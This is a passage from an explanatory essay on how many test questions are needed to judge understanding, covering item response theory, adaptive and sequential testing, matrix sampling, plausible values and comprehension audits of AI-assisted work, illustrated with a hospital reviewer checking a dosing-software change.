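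These figures are for ranking people. For a decision against a fixed standard, Shavelson and colleagues estimated that the California assessment would need 2.5 hours per pupil. In *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics*, Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995) found that pupils might have to complete as many as 9 to 17 tasks, each taking one to three hours.

A task that takes a quarter of an hour probably reveals much more than a one-minute question. But the reliability of a single task in these studies, from 0.12 to 0.32, is not far above what we would expect from a single short question. In the time Ana needs for one such task, she could answer 15 short questions, which together would have a reliability of 0.73 if their average correlation were 0.15.

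Some of what looks like an effect of the task may be an effect of the day, because most studies give each task only once and can't distinguish a person who is bad at a task from one who did badly that day. Cronbach and others raised this objection in 1997, and *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a later paper by Shavelson's team, took it up. The team's 1993 data had already suggested that the problem was serious. When 26 pupils did the paper-towel and bug tasks in May and again in October, 32% of the variance came from pupils being better at one task on both occasions. Another 59% came from pupils who did better at one task in May and at the other in October. Only 4% reflected stable differences between the pupils. However, the sample was small and most of the pupils scored high, which left few real differences to find.

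If the same is true of Ana, she might answer a question correctly today and get it wrong next month, so some of the error in her result does not depend on which question the computer drew. Testing her on several days would average out some of these changes, but a long test on one afternoon would not.

### Medical examinations

Medical educators call the same pattern *case specificity*. A doctor who handles one case well may handle the next one badly, and correlations between scores on different cases rarely exceed 0.1 to 0.3, according to *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*.

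Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024), in *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine of Australia*, studied a test that helps decide whether trainees may practise as intensive-care specialists. Each candidate examines a real patient for ten minutes, then discusses the patient with two examiners for another ten. Everyone does this twice, with different patients and examiners. Across 296 attempts from 2019 to 2022, the correlation between a candidate's scores on the two cases was only 0.30, and the reliability of the pair was 0.42. Differences between candidates explained 25% of the variance in scores, and differences between cases explained 63%. To reach a reliability of 0.80, each candidate would need 11 cases, or nearly four hours of testing.

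The two examiners' scores for each case agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91. This may overstate their agreement, because they discussed each candidate before recording their final marks. The analysis also could not separate how much of the 63% came from some patients being harder than others and how much came from gaps in a candidate's knowledge, but both can make a candidate fail because of which patients they happened to get.

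van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, compare several forms of medical examination by testing time. The last column here applies the Spearman–Brown formula to their one-hour figures.

| Format | Reliability after 1 hour | After 8 hours | Hours needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.5 |
| Short clinical stations with simulated patients | 0.54 | 0.90 | 3.4 |
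| Oral examination | 0.50 | 0.90 | 4.0 |
| Full patient simulations | 0.36 | 0.82 | 7.1 |

Each row comes from a single study, so small differences between formats mean little. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth conclude that reliability depends mainly on how widely an exam samples the subject, and that standardising the questions or the marking matters much less. An informal conversation that touches on 20 parts of the dosing change could therefore be more reliable than a carefully written test on two of them.

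These examinations cover much more material than the change to Ana's dosing program, and understanding one part of a change may predict understanding the rest better than knowing one area of medicine predicts knowing another. If so, she would need less time. But a reader could still easily follow some parts of a change with ten topics and miss others.

*Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, a study from Korea, however, found that differences between cases explained at most about 2% of the variance. Most of the variance came from the individual items within each case. If cases are the problem, the hospital should cover as many topics as it can, but if items are, several questions on one topic may do nearly as well. The Korean result doesn't make short tests safer, because the examination needed an average of more than 21 items in each of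 its eight cases for a reliability above 0.70.

### How often short tests misjudge people

The hospital still can't tell from a reliability figure how many people it will misjudge. Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer (2007), in *On the Consistency of Individual Classification Using Short Scales*, calculated this for the short questionnaires that clinics use to decide who needs treatment. They assumed that the measured trait follows a bell curve, chose a cut score, and used item response theory to work out each person's chance of getting each possible score. They then found the share of people above the cut score whom the test would classify correctly at least nine times in ten.

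| Questions | When half the group is above the cut score | When 5% of the group is above it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46% | 17% |
| 10 | 58% | 27% |
| 20 | 70% | 42% |
| 40 | 79% | 55% |

The table assumes questions of moderate quality. Using questions that separated people unusually well raised the top left figure from 46% to 66%, while allowing five levels of answer instead of right or wrong helped only slightly. When few people are above the cut score, most of those below it are far below, and even six questions classify 86% of them consistently. If hardly any of the hospital's reviewers understood the change, a short test would reliably fail most of those who didn't understand it, but it would also often fail those who did.

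Ana's test would probably do worse than these figures because Emons and colleagues used a model without lucky guesses and gave every question in the table the ideal difficulty for the cut score. They also imagined giving people the same questions each time, whereas a random draw could give someone easier or harder questions by chance.

Sijtsma found that on a simulated six-question test of modest quality, two people's scores had to differ by about three points before he could be 95% confident that one person was better than the other. He compares this to a six-centimetre ruler that can only tell objects apart if their lengths differ by three centimetres. With 20 questions, the difference had to be 5.5 points, a much smaller part of the scale. He recommends at least 20 good questions for decisions about individuals but accepts short tests for research on group averages.

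Psychologists nevertheless keep shortening their tests. Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma (2013), in *On the shortcomings of shortened tests*, reviewed shortened tests in six psychology journals from 2005 to 2010 and warned that shortening can substantially affect reliability and validity. They also simulated an employer who hires the top 10% of applicants by their total on five tests. With five questions per test, the employer hired 72% of the applicants who truly belonged in the top 10%, but only 26% of those applicants would have been hired at least nine times out of ten. With 40 questions per test, the figures were 91% and 70%. An employer who looks only at the overall quality of the people hired could easily miss how much each applicant's result depends on luck.

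### When one question is enough

Researchers who study attitudes have good reasons to use single questions. In 1997 Wanous, Reichers and Hudy combined 17 studies of job satisfaction, covering 7,682 people. Answers to a single question about overall satisfaction correlated on average at 0.63 with scores on longer questionnaires. The researchers estimated that the single question's minimum reliability was between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the assumptions, which is several times the 0.15 we have been using for a question about the dosing change.

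One reason is that a worker asked how satisfied she is with her job overall can weigh up her pay, colleagues and hours before answering, so a single question covers the whole domain. She can also answer on a scale from one to seven, which gives more information than a right or wrong answer, and there is no correct answer for her to guess.

The equivalent for Ana would be to ask how well she understood the change overall. She could answer easily, but she would be reporting her confidence, and she may not know what she has missed. A question that tests her knowledge has to be about one topic, such as what the program does when two orders arrive together, and her answer is weak evidence of how well she understands the other nine.

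Breadth is also a problem for questionnaires. *Does the length of a questionnaire matter?* (2014) describes the common criticism that personality scales with only two to five questions per trait miss much of what a broad trait such as extraversion includes. But some knowledge is narrow. If a reviewer only had to understand that the safety limit applies to each order and not to the whole day, a single question could cover all of it, and the only remaining risk would be a lucky guess.

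## Can better-chosen questions reduce the number needed?

A change with ten topics needs more than one question, but the hospital doesn't have to choose the questions at random. Some of Ana's 2,000 questions may be so easy that the partial reader and the well-informed reader would both get them right, and others may be so hard that both would have to guess. A test without those questions could be shorter.

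Testers find the useful questions with *item response theory*, which puts people and questions on the same scale. In its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the distance between the person's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 88% when the question is two units easier, and 12% when it is two units harder.

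The two-parameter model adds the question's discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. The three-parameter model also adds the guessing rate, c, as a floor:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

### How much one question reveals

The *information* in a question measures how much an answer to it narrows down a person's ability. In the three-parameter model it is:

I = a² × (1 − P)/P × ((P − c)/(1 − c))²

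Without guessing, a question's information is a² × P × (1 − P), which is largest when the person has an even chance of answering correctly. The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.3 therefore requires total information of 1/0.3², or about 11.1. In a group whose abilities have a standard deviation of one, that corresponds to a reliability of about 0.9.

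| Type of question | Chance of a right answer | Information | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination 1, perfectly matched to the person | 50% | 0.25 | 45 |
| Discrimination 1, two units too easy | 88% | 0.105 | 106 |
| Discrimination 1, two units too hard | 12% | 0.105 | 106 |
| Discrimination 2, perfectly matched | 50% | 1.00 | 12 |
| Discrimination 2, guessing rate 1/4, best match | 68% | 0.62 | 18 |

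Doubling the discrimination quadruples the information. Guessing offsets part of this gain because some right answers are luck, so the best question is slightly easy. Guessing affects hard questions most. With a discrimination of 1 and a guessing rate of 1/4, it would take 146 questions if they were two units too easy, but 402 if they were two units too hard.

A random draw includes many questions far from the person's level. Suppose the difficulties in a pool are spread evenly from three units below Ana's ability to three units above it, and she never guesses. With a discrimination of 1, she would need about 74 random questions instead of 45 matched to her level. With a discrimination of 2, she would need about 34 instead of 12. The extra questions are a larger share of the total when discrimination is higher, because each question is useful over a narrower range of abilities.

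### Choosing each question from the answers so far

The tester doesn't know Ana's ability in advance, so an *adaptive test* estimates it as she goes along. Kingsbury and Weiss (1980), in *A Comparison of Adaptive, Sequential, and Conventional Testing Strategies for Mastery Decisions*, describe a version for pass/fail decisions:

1. Convert the cut score to the ability scale by finding the ability at which a person would be expected to get that share of the whole pool right. For Ana's hospital the share is 80%.
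2. Start from an assumption about how ability is spread among the people taking the test, and ask the question with the most information at the current estimate.
3. After each answer, update the estimate and calculate a 95% interval around it.
4. Stop when the whole interval lies above or below the cut score. Otherwise, ask another question.

Because the test matches the questions to her ability, Ana will get about half of them right whether she is an expert or a beginner (or somewhat more, if she can guess). Her percentage of right answers therefore no longer estimates her domain score. The hospital has to calculate that score from the model, so the certificate's accuracy depends on how well the model describes both the questions and Ana.

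Spray and Reckase (1987), in *The Effect of Item Parameter Estimation Error on Decisions*, warn that choosing questions for the information they give can cast doubt on conclusions about the whole pool. They add that a tester could reply that the conclusion is about the ability a person needs to reach the cut score. That reply works if a single ability accounts for performance on all the questions. If Ana understands nine topics well but has misread the section on the safety limit, a single ability score can't describe her understanding. The computer may also never ask her any of the 20 questions about the limit if most reviewers find them easy, because easy questions give little information about a good reader.

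### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The hospital can shorten the test and still draw questions at random by using Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, developed for factories in the 1940s. An inspector tests light bulbs one at a time and stops when there is enough evidence to accept or reject the whole consignment. In 1969 Ferguson applied the method to pupils, testing them one question at a time.

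After each answer, the hospital calculates how probable all Ana's answers so far would be if she were the well-informed reader, and divides that by how probable they would be if she were the partial reader. If it accepts a 5% risk of each kind of error, Wald's rule is to pass her when this ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and to fail her when it falls to 1/19. As in the calculation with Bayes' rule, a right answer multiplies the ratio by about 1.32 and a wrong one divides it by four. Ana passes if her first 11 answers are right (a ratio of about 21) and fails if her first three are wrong (1/64). To pass with one mistake she needs 16 right answers, and with two mistakes she needs 21.

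Under these rules, the well-informed reader would answer about 19 questions on average and the partial reader about 14, compared with 33 on the fixed test with similar error rates. The hospital would wrongly fail the well-informed reader about 3% of the time and wrongly pass the partial reader between 4% and 5% of the time. Readers between these two need more questions. Someone with a domain score of 83% would average about 28 and occasionally need many more, so testers usually set a maximum.

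The certificate still applies to all 2,000 questions because the computer draws from the whole pool. The hospital doesn't need to know how hard any of them is.

A test can use fewer questions if the success rates for each question are known. Welch and Frick's *Computerized Adaptive Testing in Instructional Settings* gives example questions with separate success rates for students who had mastered a subject and students who hadn't. On one question the rates were 81% and 24%, so a right answer multiplies the ratio by about 3.4. On another they were 98% and 86%, so a right answer multiplies it by only 1.14. With questions like the first, Ana could pass after three right answers in a row instead of 11, but three questions can't cover ten topics.

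Mark Reckase combined Wald's test with item response theory in 1983. His version calculates the ratio for each question from the question's difficulty and discrimination, using two ability levels, one just below the cut score and one just above it.

### How many questions these methods save

Kingsbury and Weiss compared the methods on 500 simulated people, with a cut score of 60% and a maximum of 50 questions. Agreement in this table is the correlation between the test's decisions and the truth, where 1 would be perfect.

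| Method | Average length, identical questions | Agreement | Average length, varied questions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test, percentage correct | 50 | 0.88 | 50 | 0.74 |
| Wald's test | 15 | 0.87 | 16 | 0.57 |
| Adaptive test | 23 | 0.87 | 23 | 0.79 |

When the questions were alike, Wald's test used less than a third as many as the fixed test and was nearly as accurate. When they varied in difficulty, discrimination and guessing rate, Wald's test was much less accurate, and the adaptive test did best for its length. Across all conditions, including shorter maximum lengths, Wald's test saved 4% to 69% of the questions and the adaptive test saved 6% to 54%.

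The comparison is somewhat unfair to Wald's test. Kingsbury and Weiss generated the answers with the model the adaptive test uses. Everyone's questions also came from the same small set, and the first ten of the varied questions happened to be much harder than average. If a hospital drew new questions for each reviewer, they wouldn't all get the same hard start, although any one reviewer could still get hard questions early by chance.

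*The Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Educational Testing* (Eggen, 2008) simulated 5,000 people each answering up to 25 questions from a bank of 250 real mathematics questions. Reckase's version of Wald's test needed 9 to 23 questions on average, depending on its settings, and classified 94% to 96% of people correctly. The shortest tests were almost as accurate as the longest. But conditions were favourable, because most of the questions required a short written answer, which makes guessing difficult, and the questions discriminated well, with a typical discrimination of about 1.6 on a scale where the population's abilities have a standard deviation of one.

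Welch and Frick had 38 student volunteers answer all 85 questions in a pool on computers in education, so they could check each early decision against the full test. For the 20 students who got the questions in random order, Wald's test stopped after 23 questions on average and agreed with the full test on 18 of the 19 whom the full test could classify. For the other 18 students, a computer chose the questions that best separated masters from nonmasters. This method stopped after 13 questions on average and agreed with the full test on all 14 whom the full test could classify.

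These groups are too small to show how rare the errors are. The full test is also an imperfect standard. When Welch and Frick put a 98% confidence interval around each full score, 15 of the 38 students were too close to the 85% cut score to classify, even after 85 questions.

### A licensing examination

The NCLEX, which nurses must pass for a licence in the United States, has been adaptive since 1994. According to NCSBN's *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026), each candidate answers 85 to 150 questions within five hours. Fifteen of these are unscored trial questions, according to ATI (2026), so the result depends on at least 70 answers.

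The computer looks for questions that the candidate has about a 50% chance of answering correctly, but it must also meet a quota for each subject so that none is left out. Questions about drugs and intravenous treatment, for example, make up 13% to 19% of the test for registered nurses. Ana's hospital could similarly require at least one question on the safety limit, but it would then need to weight the answers to estimate her score on the whole pool.

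After the minimum number of questions, the computer stops the test once it can place the candidate above or below the passing standard with 95% confidence. If it still can't after 150 questions, the candidate passes if her final ability estimate is at or above the standard, so some nurses pass without meeting the 95% rule.

The NCLEX covers all of entry-level nursing, so its length is weak evidence of how many questions a single software change would need. But even with advantages that should shorten a test, such as a large pool of questions of known difficulty, its minimum is several times the 11 right answers that could pass Ana under Wald's test. Eleven answers can be enough for Ana only because we assumed she must be one of two readers with very different scores.

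### Several questions about one passage

The NCLEX includes three case studies with six questions each. Asking several questions about one case saves reading time, but a candidate who misunderstands the case may get several of them wrong for the same reason, so six answers about one case provide less evidence than six answers about unrelated cases.

Let ρ be the correlation that remains between answers about the same passage once we account for ability. The average of m such answers has a variance 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be if they were independent, so they are worth only this many independent answers:

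m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, six questions about one case provide as much information as three independent questions, and the 18 case-study questions provide as much as nine. Questions about a single passage can never provide more information than 1/ρ, or five, independent questions, however many the tester asks.

Item response theory normally assumes that this leftover correlation is zero, which is called *local independence*. If questions come in groups of five with a ρ of 0.2, and the tester ignores the correlation, a reported standard error of 0.30 should be about 0.40. Ignoring it would also make Wald's test stop too early. Eleven right answers about two paragraphs of an explanation are much weaker evidence than eleven spread across the whole explanation.

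All of Ana's questions are about one explanation, and many may depend on the same sentence. This is fine when the computer draws each question separately from all 2,000, because her domain score already accounts for the chance of drawing a question about something she misread. It causes problems when the hospital picks a paragraph and asks several questions about it, or uses a model that treats those answers as independent.

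### Questions that nobody has answered

An adaptive test depends on knowing each question's difficulty, which testers normally learn from people's answers. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes how testers put new questions into live exams without scoring them, then analyse the results. Welch and Frick report that item response theory needs answers from 200 to 1,000 people, depending on the model. At 200 answers per question, Ana's pool would need 400,000 answers, or about 6,700 hours at a minute each. Welch and Frick's simpler method needs about 50 people to answer every question, which would still take nearly 1,700 hours.

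An examination board can spread the work of trying out questions over many years of candidates. Ana's explanation and its questions are new, and perhaps only a few people will ever read the explanation. Trying out the questions would use up the hospital's reviewers, leaving none to test.

Several research groups are trying to predict difficulty without testing the questions on people. For example, *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026) uses language models to identify the solution steps, skills and likely misconceptions in mathematics questions, then predicts difficulty from these features. The difficulty of medical questions has proved hard to predict. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) asked models which of two questions candidates would find harder, and included each question in at least 40 such comparisons. They combined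 the results with simple features, such as the question's length, and with signs of how uncertain other models' answers were.

The rank correlation between the best predictions and the real difficulties was 0.45 for questions from the American doctors' licensing exam and 0.49 for questions from the physician assistants' exam. (A rank correlation is 1 when the order is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.) The best system in a 2024 competition on the same doctors' questions reached 0.25. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as the combined method, at 0.44 and 0.49, just by rating each question once.

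For the physician assistants' questions, Xiong and colleagues' predictions were typically wrong by about one unit on the Rasch scale, slightly better than the 1.16 units for a method that used only features such as length. Choosing questions by these predictions would shorten a test only a little for a person of average ability. To reach a standard error of 0.3, that person would need about 57 questions if the tester knew nothing about their difficulty, about 54 if the tester used the predictions, and 45 if every question were perfectly matched to the person's ability. For someone one unit above average, the predictions would reduce the number more, from about 65 to 54. Their method also learned from hundreds of questions of known difficulty from the same examination, and Ana's hospital has no such questions.

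More capable models don't necessarily predict question difficulty better. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked models to label reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. They scored the labels using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The older GPT-4.1 did best among the large models, at 0.58. ConvBERT, a much smaller model the researchers had trained on questions with known difficulty levels, reached 0.63.

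At its default setting, GPT-5 scored only 0.20. It labelled 89% of the medium questions and 57% of the hard ones as easy, and it labelled no questions as hard. GPT-5.4 correctly labelled about 5% of the hard questions. Wang and colleagues suspect a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that answers every question easily can't predict which ones people will struggle with. Telling GPT-5 to answer as a weak student raised its kappa from 0.14 to 0.43 on a larger set of the questions, but the same instruction didn't help most other models much.

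GPT-5 still ranked the questions by difficulty moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.46. It mainly failed to judge their absolute difficulty, which could distort an adaptive test. If a model underestimated every question's difficulty by the same amount, the error would cancel out, because the hospital would use the same predictions to convert its cut score to the ability scale. But if the model judged the easy questions correctly and underestimated the hard ones, good readers would get too little credit for their answers, because the adaptive test gives them harder questions.

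The difficulty of Ana's questions depends partly on the explanation, not just on their wording. A question about two simultaneous orders may be easy if the explanation includes a worked example and very hard if it covers the case in half a sentence. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) simulates students at different levels of ability and concludes that such methods are useful for low-stakes trials but not yet reliable enough for high-stakes ones.

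The hospital can use uncertain predictions to choose questions without making the certificate depend on their accuracy. It could sort the pool into an easier half and a harder half, draw three questions from the harder half for every one from the easier half, and give each answer from the easier half three times the weight. The weighted average would still estimate Ana's domain score, even if the sorting were poor. If a reader at the cut score would get 98% of the easier half right and 62% of the harder half, this method needs about 39% fewer questions than simple random drawing for the same precision. If the sorting is worthless and the reader would get 80% of each half right, it needs about a third more.

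## What can be learned when many people answer a few questions each?

A hospital that wants to know whether an explanation works, rather than whether Ana understood it, can ask each reader only a few questions. Suppose 400 reviewers, at all the hospitals that use the dosing program, read the explanation and then answer five questions each. The computer draws the questions at random from the 2,000, separately for each reviewer. The reviewers' domain scores average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

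For a reviewer with domain score p, the share of the five questions answered correctly varies by luck, with a variance of p(1 − p)/5. Averaged over these reviewers, p(1 − p) is 0.70 − 0.70² − 0.15², or 0.1875, so the variance from luck is 0.0375. The standard error of one reviewer's score is the square root of this variance, about 0.19.

The group average has a much smaller error because the luck of 400 people mostly cancels out. Individual reviewers' results have a variance of 0.06, of which 0.15² comes from differences in knowledge and 0.0375 from luck. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.012, so the hospital can estimate the average domain score as 70%, plus or minus about 2.4 points. But a reviewer whose own domain score is 70% is about as likely to get two or fewer questions right as to get all five.

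### Why the questions should differ

The estimate would be far worse if all 400 reviewers answered the same five questions, because those five might be unusually hard or easy. If the share of reviewers who can answer a question has a standard deviation of 0.2 across the question pool, the group average would have a standard error of about 0.09, and adding more reviewers would hardly reduce it.

Giving different people different small parts of a large question pool is called *matrix sampling*. Frederic Lord did much of the early work on it at the Educational Testing Service. In *Estimating Norms by Item Sampling* (1961), he compared two ways to estimate how 1,000 people would score on a 70-question test. A tester could give the whole test to 100 of them, or give each of the 1,000 a different sample of seven questions. Both plans collect 7,000 answers. With real data, the second plan estimated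 the distribution of scores slightly better than most samples of 100 people would have done. In *Item Sampling in Test Theory and in Research Design* (1965), Lord derived formulas for the sampling errors and showed that studies of group averages could use the method to get more from the same effort.

The same trade-off applies to the dosing questions. Each row here collects 2,000 answers:

| Reviewers | Questions each | Standard error of the group average | Standard error of one reviewer's score |
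|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.035 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.018 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 5 | 0.012 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.43 |

Asking one reviewer a hundred questions reveals a lot about her but little about the other people who might have read the explanation. However, each extra reviewer has to read the explanation, which may take an hour. At that rate, going from 400 reviewers to 2,000 would add 1,600 hours of reading and barely improve the estimate. Schools don't have this problem because their pupils have already had the lessons.

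With at least two questions per person, the hospital can also estimate how much reviewers' domain scores vary. If everyone had a domain score of 0.70, both answers would be right in 49% of pairs from the same reviewer. If scores averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the figure would be 0.70² + 0.15², or 51.25%, because strong reviewers tend to get both right. Five questions give ten pairs per reviewer, so with 400 reviewers the hospital could estimate a standard deviation of 0.15 to within about 0.03. It could then estimate how many reviewers are weak, but not identify them.

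These calculations assume that the reviewers are independent, but colleagues may discuss the change or share a misunderstanding. If the 400 reviewers come from 20 teams of 20, and the scores of two people on the same team have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises from 0.012 to about 0.021.

### How national surveys divide up the questions

Since 1969, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has measured what American pupils know. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs it, sorts the questions into blocks and combines the blocks into test forms. According to NCES's *Student Test Form and Booklet Block Design*, each pupil answers questions on only one subject and spends about an hour and a half on the assessment, including survey questions.

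NCES's *Example of a BIB Design* gives a small example. Five blocks of questions, A to E, make ten booklets of two blocks each: AB, BC, CD, DE, EA, AC, BD, CE, DA and EB. Each block appears with every other block once, and comes first twice and second twice, so that pupils' tiredness doesn't make one block look harder than the rest. Each pupil sees two-fifths of the questions. Because some pupils take each pair of blocks, analysts can calculate how performance on any two blocks correlates. If Ana's hospital treated its ten topics as blocks and used the same design, it would need 45 booklets.

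In 2024, NAEP gave 117,900 fourth-graders and 115,200 eighth-graders 60 minutes of mathematics questions each, according to NCES's *Explore Results for the 2024 NAEP Mathematics Assessment*. A result for a single state needs far fewer pupils. NCES plans to test 2,000 to 3,000 per state and 1,000 to 2,000 per participating city district, according to its *National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) 2026 Supporting Statement Part B* (2025).

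The choice of pupils matters as much as the choice of questions. NAEP picks schools at random, with larger schools more likely to be chosen, and then picks pupils at random within them. It adjusts the results for schools and pupils who don't take part. To estimate the error, it recalculates each result on many portions of the sample, which allows for similarities between pupils at the same school. A hospital that tested only volunteers would probably get its keenest reviewers, and asking more questions wouldn't correct that bias.

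The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS) tests fourth- and eighth-graders every four years. Yin and Foy, in *TIMSS 2023 Assessment Design*, describe 28 blocks of questions for each grade, half in mathematics and half in science, with about 10 to 14 questions per block in fourth grade and 12 to 18 in eighth. Each pupil takes one of 14 booklets, which contains four blocks, or about a seventh of the questions. Every block appears in two booklets, alongside different blocks each time. According to NCES, countries must test at least 4,000 pupils per grade, which gives an average of about 570 answers to each question.

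TIMSS also adapts the difficulty, but to each country rather than each person. Every country uses all 14 booklets, half of which are harder than the rest. Countries that average above 550, on a scale where 500 was the international average in 1995, aim to give the harder booklets to 70% of their pupils. This provides some of the benefit of matching questions to ability without a computer having to judge each pupil's ability during the test.

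Eight of the 14 blocks in each subject also appeared in the 2019 study, so TIMSS can measure change over time. Ana's hospital could do the same by keeping some questions and adding new ones when the explainer rewrites its explanation. The old questions would have to stay secret, or the second group might do better only because the first had told them what to expect.

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *International launch of PISA 2025* (Cormann, 2026) reports that more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 test, representing about 33 million. Cormann compared the method to an opinion poll. Each round examines one of three core subjects in detail, and in 2025 that was science (OECD, *What is PISA*). In 2022, when the main subject was mathematics, 94% of students in a typical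 country spent an hour on mathematics and an hour on one other subject, according to the OECD. The other 6% took two minor subjects and no mathematics.

### Plausible values

The average is easy to calculate from such data, but the share of people who reach a standard is harder to find. Suppose the hospital wants to know how many of its 400 reviewers have a domain score of at least 80%. If their domain scores follow a smooth curve (a beta distribution) with the average and standard deviation given above, about 29% of them do. But about 55% will get at least four of their five questions right. Luck spreads out the test scores, giving them a standard deviation of about 0.24 instead of 0.15.

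The hospital would overcorrect if it replaced each reviewer's test score with the best estimate of her domain score, given her answers and what it knows about the group. A reviewer with five right answers gets an estimate of 81%, and one with none gets 44%. These estimates vary too little, with a standard deviation of only about 0.09, and 24% of them are at or above 80%.

Robert Mislevy and colleagues at ETS developed a solution for NAEP in the 1980s, building on Donald Rubin's method for filling gaps in survey data. Instead of one estimate per pupil, they used several random draws from the range of abilities that the pupil might have, called *plausible values*. PISA uses the method too. OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) lists its main stages as item response theory, a regression on pupils' characteristics, and the generation of the plausible values. In full, the procedure works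 like this:

1. Estimate the difficulty of every question from all the pupils' answers. The overlapping booklets put the questions on a common scale.
2. Use what is known about the pupils, such as their school and their answers to a background questionnaire, to predict how ability is spread among pupils of each kind.
3. For each pupil, combine this prediction with her own answers using Bayes' rule. The result is a curve showing how probable each level of ability is for her.
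4. Draw several values at random from the curve.
5. Calculate the result of interest, such as the share of pupils above a cut score, using everyone's first value. Repeat with everyone's second value, and so on, and average the results.
6. Use the differences between these results to measure the uncertainty that comes from giving each pupil so few questions.

If M is the number of values per pupil, U is the average sampling variance calculated as though the values were real scores, and B is the variance between the M results, then the total variance is:

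V = U + (1 + 1/M) × B

Suppose Ana gets four of her five questions right. If the only background information is the group's average and spread, her curve centres on about 74%, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. Five plausible values drawn from it might be 81%, 69%, 58%, 86% and 75%. Two of these reach the 80% cut score, which is consistent with her chance of about 33% of having reached it. Even five right answers would raise that chance to only 60%. Across all 400 reviewers, though, the values have the right standard deviation, 0.15, and about 29% of them reach 80%. Treating one set of values as real scores would give a standard error of 0.0075 for the group average. Including B, the variance between the sets' averages, raises it to the correct figure of about 0.012.

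NAEP does not report scores for individual pupils or schools, according to NCES's *National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) 2024 Part A Supporting Statement* (2023). The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets NAEP policy, adds that the law forbids such scores and that the assessment is not a tool for diagnosing individuals' needs. Plausible values can't serve as individual scores either, because they contain deliberate random variation. Two pupils with identical answers and backgrounds will get different values, and the same pupil's value will change from one draw to the next.

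The values the model gives a person also depend on that person's background. If reviewers with ten years' experience usually do better, the model will tend to give an experienced reviewer higher values than a new one with exactly the same answers. This makes the results for the two groups more accurate. But if the values were used to decide whether Ana may sign off a change to the dosing program, the decision would depend partly on her employment history.

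Leaving a characteristic out of the model causes a different problem, which is that it can hide part of a real difference between groups. If night-shift reviewers really score ten points lower but the model doesn't include shift, the plausible values will show a gap of less than four points. This happens because, with only five answers each, the model pulls everyone strongly towards the overall average. The hospital therefore has to decide which groups to compare before it generates the values. *Theoretical considerations on scaling methodology in PISA* examines the assumptions behind these models and also stresses the need to check how well they fit the data.

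### Certifying the explanation without certifying a reader

To measure how much reviewers learned from the explanation, the hospital could pick another 400 reviewers at random to answer five questions each before reading it. If they average 60% and those who have read it average 70%, the explanation raised the average by ten percentage points, give or take about 3.5. This is strong evidence about the explanation's effect on this audience, but it does not show that any particular reviewer reaches 80%.

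A smaller audience gives a less precise answer. With 20 reviewers in each group, the margin on the difference would be about 16 points, so a ten-point gain could easily be luck. Asking each reviewer 20 questions instead of five would reduce the margin to about 11 points. More questions than that would help little, because the main uncertainty comes from which 20 people happened to be in each group.

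Results for one part of the explanation are also less precise. The 400 reviewers give about 200 answers on each of the ten topics, so the margin for a typical topic is about six points. They give only about 20 answers on the safety limit, so its margin is about 20 points. If the hospital reserved one of each reviewer's five questions for the limit, it would have at least 400 answers and a margin below five points, but it would have to give those answers less weight when estimating the average domain score.

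### Auditing a sample of the work

An organisation can also sample pieces of work and check whether anyone responsible for each one understands it. Bodkin and colleagues propose this for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, and call it a *comprehension audit*. Auditors choose a *contribution*, a meaningful unit of research or development, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did.

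The auditors study the work first and prepare an agenda. They then notify the team and hold a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, soon enough afterwards that the team doesn't have time to learn what it hadn't understood. As in a thesis defence, team members explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, and the auditors follow up on answers that sound rehearsed. The team may use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or compose answers.

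The team must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, but it needs only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain more about what happens inside a trained model than the field as a whole understands.

At least one person on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the contribution. This standard differs from both an individual's domain score and a group average. Suppose three people each understand 60% of a contribution, and their gaps are unrelated. Together they will cover about 94% of it, even though the group average is still 60%. If all three learned about the work from the same AI explanation, they will probably share many gaps, and the team will cover much less than 94%.

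The auditors award one of three grades:

- **Pass:** the team showed at least acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined.
- **Conditional pass:** the team has a gap in a noncritical area, or has lost someone who understood part of the work, and must fix this by a deadline.
- **Failure:** the team has a significant gap in something important, or a general pattern of poor understanding. One critical gap is enough.

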